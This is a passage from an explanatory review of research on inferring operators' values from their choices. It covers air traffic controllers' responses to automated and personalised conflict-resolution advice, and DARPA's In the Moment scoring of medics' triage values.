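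This matters because the Irish experiment defined a controller's own solution by those details. A controller might always send one aircraft behind the other without minding which goes behind. If one is flying west and the other north, the controller can do this by turning the westbound aircraft left or the northbound aircraft right. Switching between the two turns would count as a reversal under the consistency axioms, even though the controller followed the same rule each time.

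However, indifference explains a changed choice better than it explains a rejection. A controller who considers two solutions equally good has no reason to reject one and take the trouble to enter the other, unless they had already planned around the other. The timing of the advice could therefore matter. In the Swedish study, eight people always first acted on the conflict within the same 15-second window, but the other six people's times were spread over 22 to 35 seconds. Advice that arrives at a fixed moment will reach some controllers before they have a plan and others after.

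The Irish controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', although they believed that a machine had produced both. A general distrust of automation could lower acceptance of all the advice, but it can't explain this difference.

To test for distrust more directly, the researchers told the five experienced Swedish controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation, though the solutions were the same for both. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, and the one they rejected supposedly came from automation. With so few cases, the true rejection rate for "human" advice could still be about a quarter, even though the controllers accepted all ten pieces.

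In a questionnaire afterwards, the controllers tended to say that the human's solutions were safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two of the five also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One controller said there was "no reason to distrust" the suggestions. This is a problem for revealed preference, because these professionals accepted actions that they ranked below another available one, and a log would record those cases as approval.

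**Failure to understand the advice.** The nine trainees received advice on two versions of the display. The simpler one showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the fuller one showed which combinations of heading and speed were safe. Trainees accepted 13 of 18 pieces of advice with each version. They found the advice easier to understand on the fuller display, but they also found that display more cluttered.

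The experiment doesn't rule out misunderstanding as a cause, since neither display explained why the system had picked one solution over another. The trainees may have understood the conflict better and still not known the reason for the advice. They accepted their own solutions 14 times out of 18 and the others 12 times out of 18. This difference is in the same direction as in Ireland, but it amounts to only two choices.

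The display may also have affected which solutions trainees preferred. The researchers had recorded the original choices on the simpler display, but trainees tended to use speed changes more often on the fuller one, so a solution that matched a trainee's preference on one display might not have matched it on the other.

Inconsistency has the most support of the three explanations. Westin and colleagues conclude that it could have caused the rejections, but that the researchers may also have looked for consistency in the wrong features of the solutions. Both could be true, but the follow-ups used different controllers and a different conflict, so we can't say how many of the 64 rejections each explains.

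### Advice fitted to individual controllers

A later project, MAHALO, set out to train a machine-learning model on each controller's solutions and use it to give personalised advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyse data from 32 of them. The controllers averaged 21 years in the job at the Italian site and 16.5 at the Swedish one.

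Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts (six scenarios, six times each). This was too little data to train a reliable model of one person, so the researchers based the personal advice on consistent patterns in each controller's six solutions to a scenario. They had enough data to train a model on the whole group. The third kind of advice came from another model, which did not use the controllers' choices and searched for solutions that kept the aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

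Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned for 18 runs, nine with each of two scenarios. They received every combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation. They didn't only accept or reject. They could also nudge the suggested heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. (Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright.)

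The results depended on the site and the scenario. The table includes the distance the optimised advice was designed to leave between the aircraft at their closest point.

| | Distance in the optimised advice | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised advice above personal and group advice |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 nautical miles | No clear overall difference |
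| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised advice above group advice |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group advice above optimised advice |

The first row is the most surprising. When the advice came without an explanation, the Italian controllers rated the optimised solution as closer to what they would have done than the solution based on their own past choices. They also changed its distance less, by an average of 0.5 miles compared with 1.6 miles for the personal advice.

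One reason may be that the personal advice was a poor summary. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much distance they left, so six choices may not have revealed a clear pattern. Another possible reason is that the patterns were accurate, but the controllers hadn't thought of the optimised solution and preferred it once they saw it.

Westin and colleagues think the distance between aircraft explains much of the mixed results. Controllers generally have to keep aircraft at the same altitude at least five miles apart, and they choose any margin beyond that themselves. The optimised advice left a small margin in Italy and a large one in Sweden. The researchers split the controllers at each site into two groups by how close their usual distance was to that of the optimised advice, and the closer group mostly responded better to it. In Swedish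 scenario B with the fullest explanation, for example, the median change was about 1 mile for the closer group and 3.2 miles for the other.

This comparison needs some caution. With seven measures, four combinations of site and scenario, and three levels of explanation, there were 84 possible differences between the groups. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, and we would expect about four by chance. One of the eleven was in the opposite direction to that expected, as the more distant group rated the optimised advice higher.

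Still, the distance is a promising measure because it reflects a controller's values much more closely than the choice of aircraft does. A controller who leaves ten miles instead of seven usually accepts a longer detour for more protection, though a wide margin could also come from local practice or from a belief that aircraft don't hold their headings well. Because distance varies along a scale, an analyst can also learn from the size of a correction. If a controller cuts the distance from 10.5 miles to 8, the change shows that they find the margin excessive and gives some idea of how excessive. But if changing the advice takes effort, they may stop adjusting before they reach the distance they would have chosen unaided.

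More explanation didn't make controllers accept more advice overall, and if anything they responded less favourably. The fullest explanation stated the distance the system was aiming for, which made it easier for controllers to notice when they disagreed. This helps with inferring their values, because a rejection by someone who understands the advice reveals more than an acceptance by someone who doesn't.

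The paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable is too strong, since personal advice was clearly better than optimised advice in only one of the four comparisons of agreement. Westin's thesis also raises the ethical problem that advice that imitates its user can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. Operators may be most comfortable with a system that repeats their own mistakes.

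### Scoring what medics value

Battlefield triage raises harder questions of value than the choice of a heading. A medic with several casualties may have to decide whether it matters who caused the incident, or which side a casualty was fighting on. In the Moment, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, tries to measure how medics answer such questions and to build algorithms that decide in similar ways. It scores medics on attributes that include:

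- *Merit focus:* how much weight the medic gives to what a casualty deserves.
- *Affiliation focus:* how much weight the medic gives to the group a casualty belongs to.
- *Personal safety:* how much weight the medic gives to their own safety when others need help.
- *Search or stay:* whether the medic tends to look for more casualties or stay with those already found.

The scores come from the medic's choices in written scenarios. As a simplified, invented example of how a score can be computed, suppose each scenario has one casualty who is more badly hurt but caused the incident, and another who was injured trying to help. The difference in medical urgency varies from 0 to 10 points. A medic treats the helper first when the difference is 2 points or less, and the more urgent casualty first when it is 3 or more. Merit is worth between 2 and 3 points of urgency to this medic. Dividing the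 midpoint, 2.5, by 10 gives a score of 0.25.

The same scenarios can produce a score for an algorithm. If the algorithm doesn't switch until the difference is about 6 points, its score is 0.6. A simple measure of alignment is 1 minus the gap between the two scores, or 0.65 here.

An average over several attributes can hide a serious disagreement on one of them. One algorithm might differ from the medic by 0.2 on each of the four attributes, while another might match on three and differ by 0.8 on affiliation. Both have an average alignment of 0.8, but the medic might accept the first and be appalled by the second.

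#### From written scenarios to virtual reality

The programme also uses virtual reality to check whether scores from the written version predict what medics do when they move among simulated casualties. This test is demanding because the medic has to notice the facts that the written version spelled out, and can no longer consider each dilemma separately.

Someone who ignores the scores and predicts the most common choice for every medic may already be right most of the time. The scores are useful only if they improve on that by identifying which medics will choose differently. Even if every medic gives merit less weight in virtual reality, the written scores could still correctly identify who gives it the most, because a shift in the scores need not change their order.

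#### What a correlation of 0.22 supports

If the scores capture something that medics care about, medics should trust an algorithm more when it resembles them. Among 63 participants, the correlation between similarity and trust was about 0.22, so similarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

Another way to see the size of the effect is to pick two participants at random. The one who is more similar to the algorithm will also be the one who trusts it more about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if similarity made no difference. (This assumes that both measures roughly follow a normal distribution.)

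The estimate is also imprecise. If each participant contributes one measure of similarity and one of trust, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.44, so the true relationship could be moderately strong or absent. A study would need about 160 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size.

So the figure weakly supports the idea that people trust decision-makers who share their values, but it doesn't support choosing an algorithm for a particular medic based on their scores. A low correlation also doesn't prove the scores are wrong, since a medic may share an algorithm's values but still distrust it because they doubt it can recognise a collapsed lung.

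Whether a medic would delegate decisions to an algorithm is different from how much they say they trust it. Delegation is closer to what matters in practice, but like other choices, it can be hard to interpret. A medic might delegate because the algorithm's decisions reflect similar values, because it is faster, or because they would rather not be responsible for the outcome.

The scores come from medics choosing without a recommended action to accept or reject. This makes the scores cleaner measures of the medics' values, because no recommendation could sway the choices. A written scenario can also describe an emergency without making the reader hurry. We therefore can't tell from the scores how the same medics would choose with a marked recommendation on the screen and a few seconds to respond.

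### Repeating a choice and carrying over a value

The MUFASA experiment tested whether a controller would endorse the same action in the same conflict, while In the Moment tests whether values inferred in one setting predict choices in another. An operator who passes either test would not necessarily pass the other.

A controller who always turns the northbound aircraft because a manual requires it will repeat that choice reliably, but this won't help us predict what the controller does in a case the manual doesn't cover. A controller who cares only about leaving eight miles between aircraft may turn a different aircraft each time. This controller would look inconsistent in MUFASA, but an analyst who had measured the preferred distance could predict a good deal about the next conflict.

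MAHALO came close to testing this kind of prediction. The researchers used the distances that controllers left in the first session to explain their reactions to advice in the second. But both scenarios in the second session had appeared in the first, so the controllers had already resolved those conflicts six times. A stricter test would use four of the six scenarios to estimate each controller's preferred distance, then predict how they respond to advice in the other two.
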